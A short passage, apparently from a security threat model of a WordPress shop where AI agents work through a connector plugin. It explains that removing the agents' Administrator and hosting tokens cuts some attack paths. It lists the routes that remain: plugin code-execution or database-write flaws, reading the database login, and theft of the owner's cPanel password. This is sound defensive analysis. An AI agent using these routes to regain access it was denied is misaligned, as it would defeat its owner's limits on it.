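The graph of the hosting environment has also changed. The agents no longer hold an Administrator's token or a hosting token, so the arrows from those positions no longer apply to them. The arrow from an Administrator account to running code on the server is gone too, unless the site already has a plugin that runs stored PHP. Without such a plugin, someone who steals an Administrator's password can still read every order and deface the pages, but has no easy way to plant a web shell.

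Two steps in an attack remain possible because WordPress can't work without the access they use. Code on the server can still read the database login, and anyone who can write to the database can still create an Administrator. A flaw in any plugin, including the connector, that lets a stranger run code or write to the database therefore gives an attacker as much access as before. So does malware on the owner's laptop that steals the owner's cPanel password.
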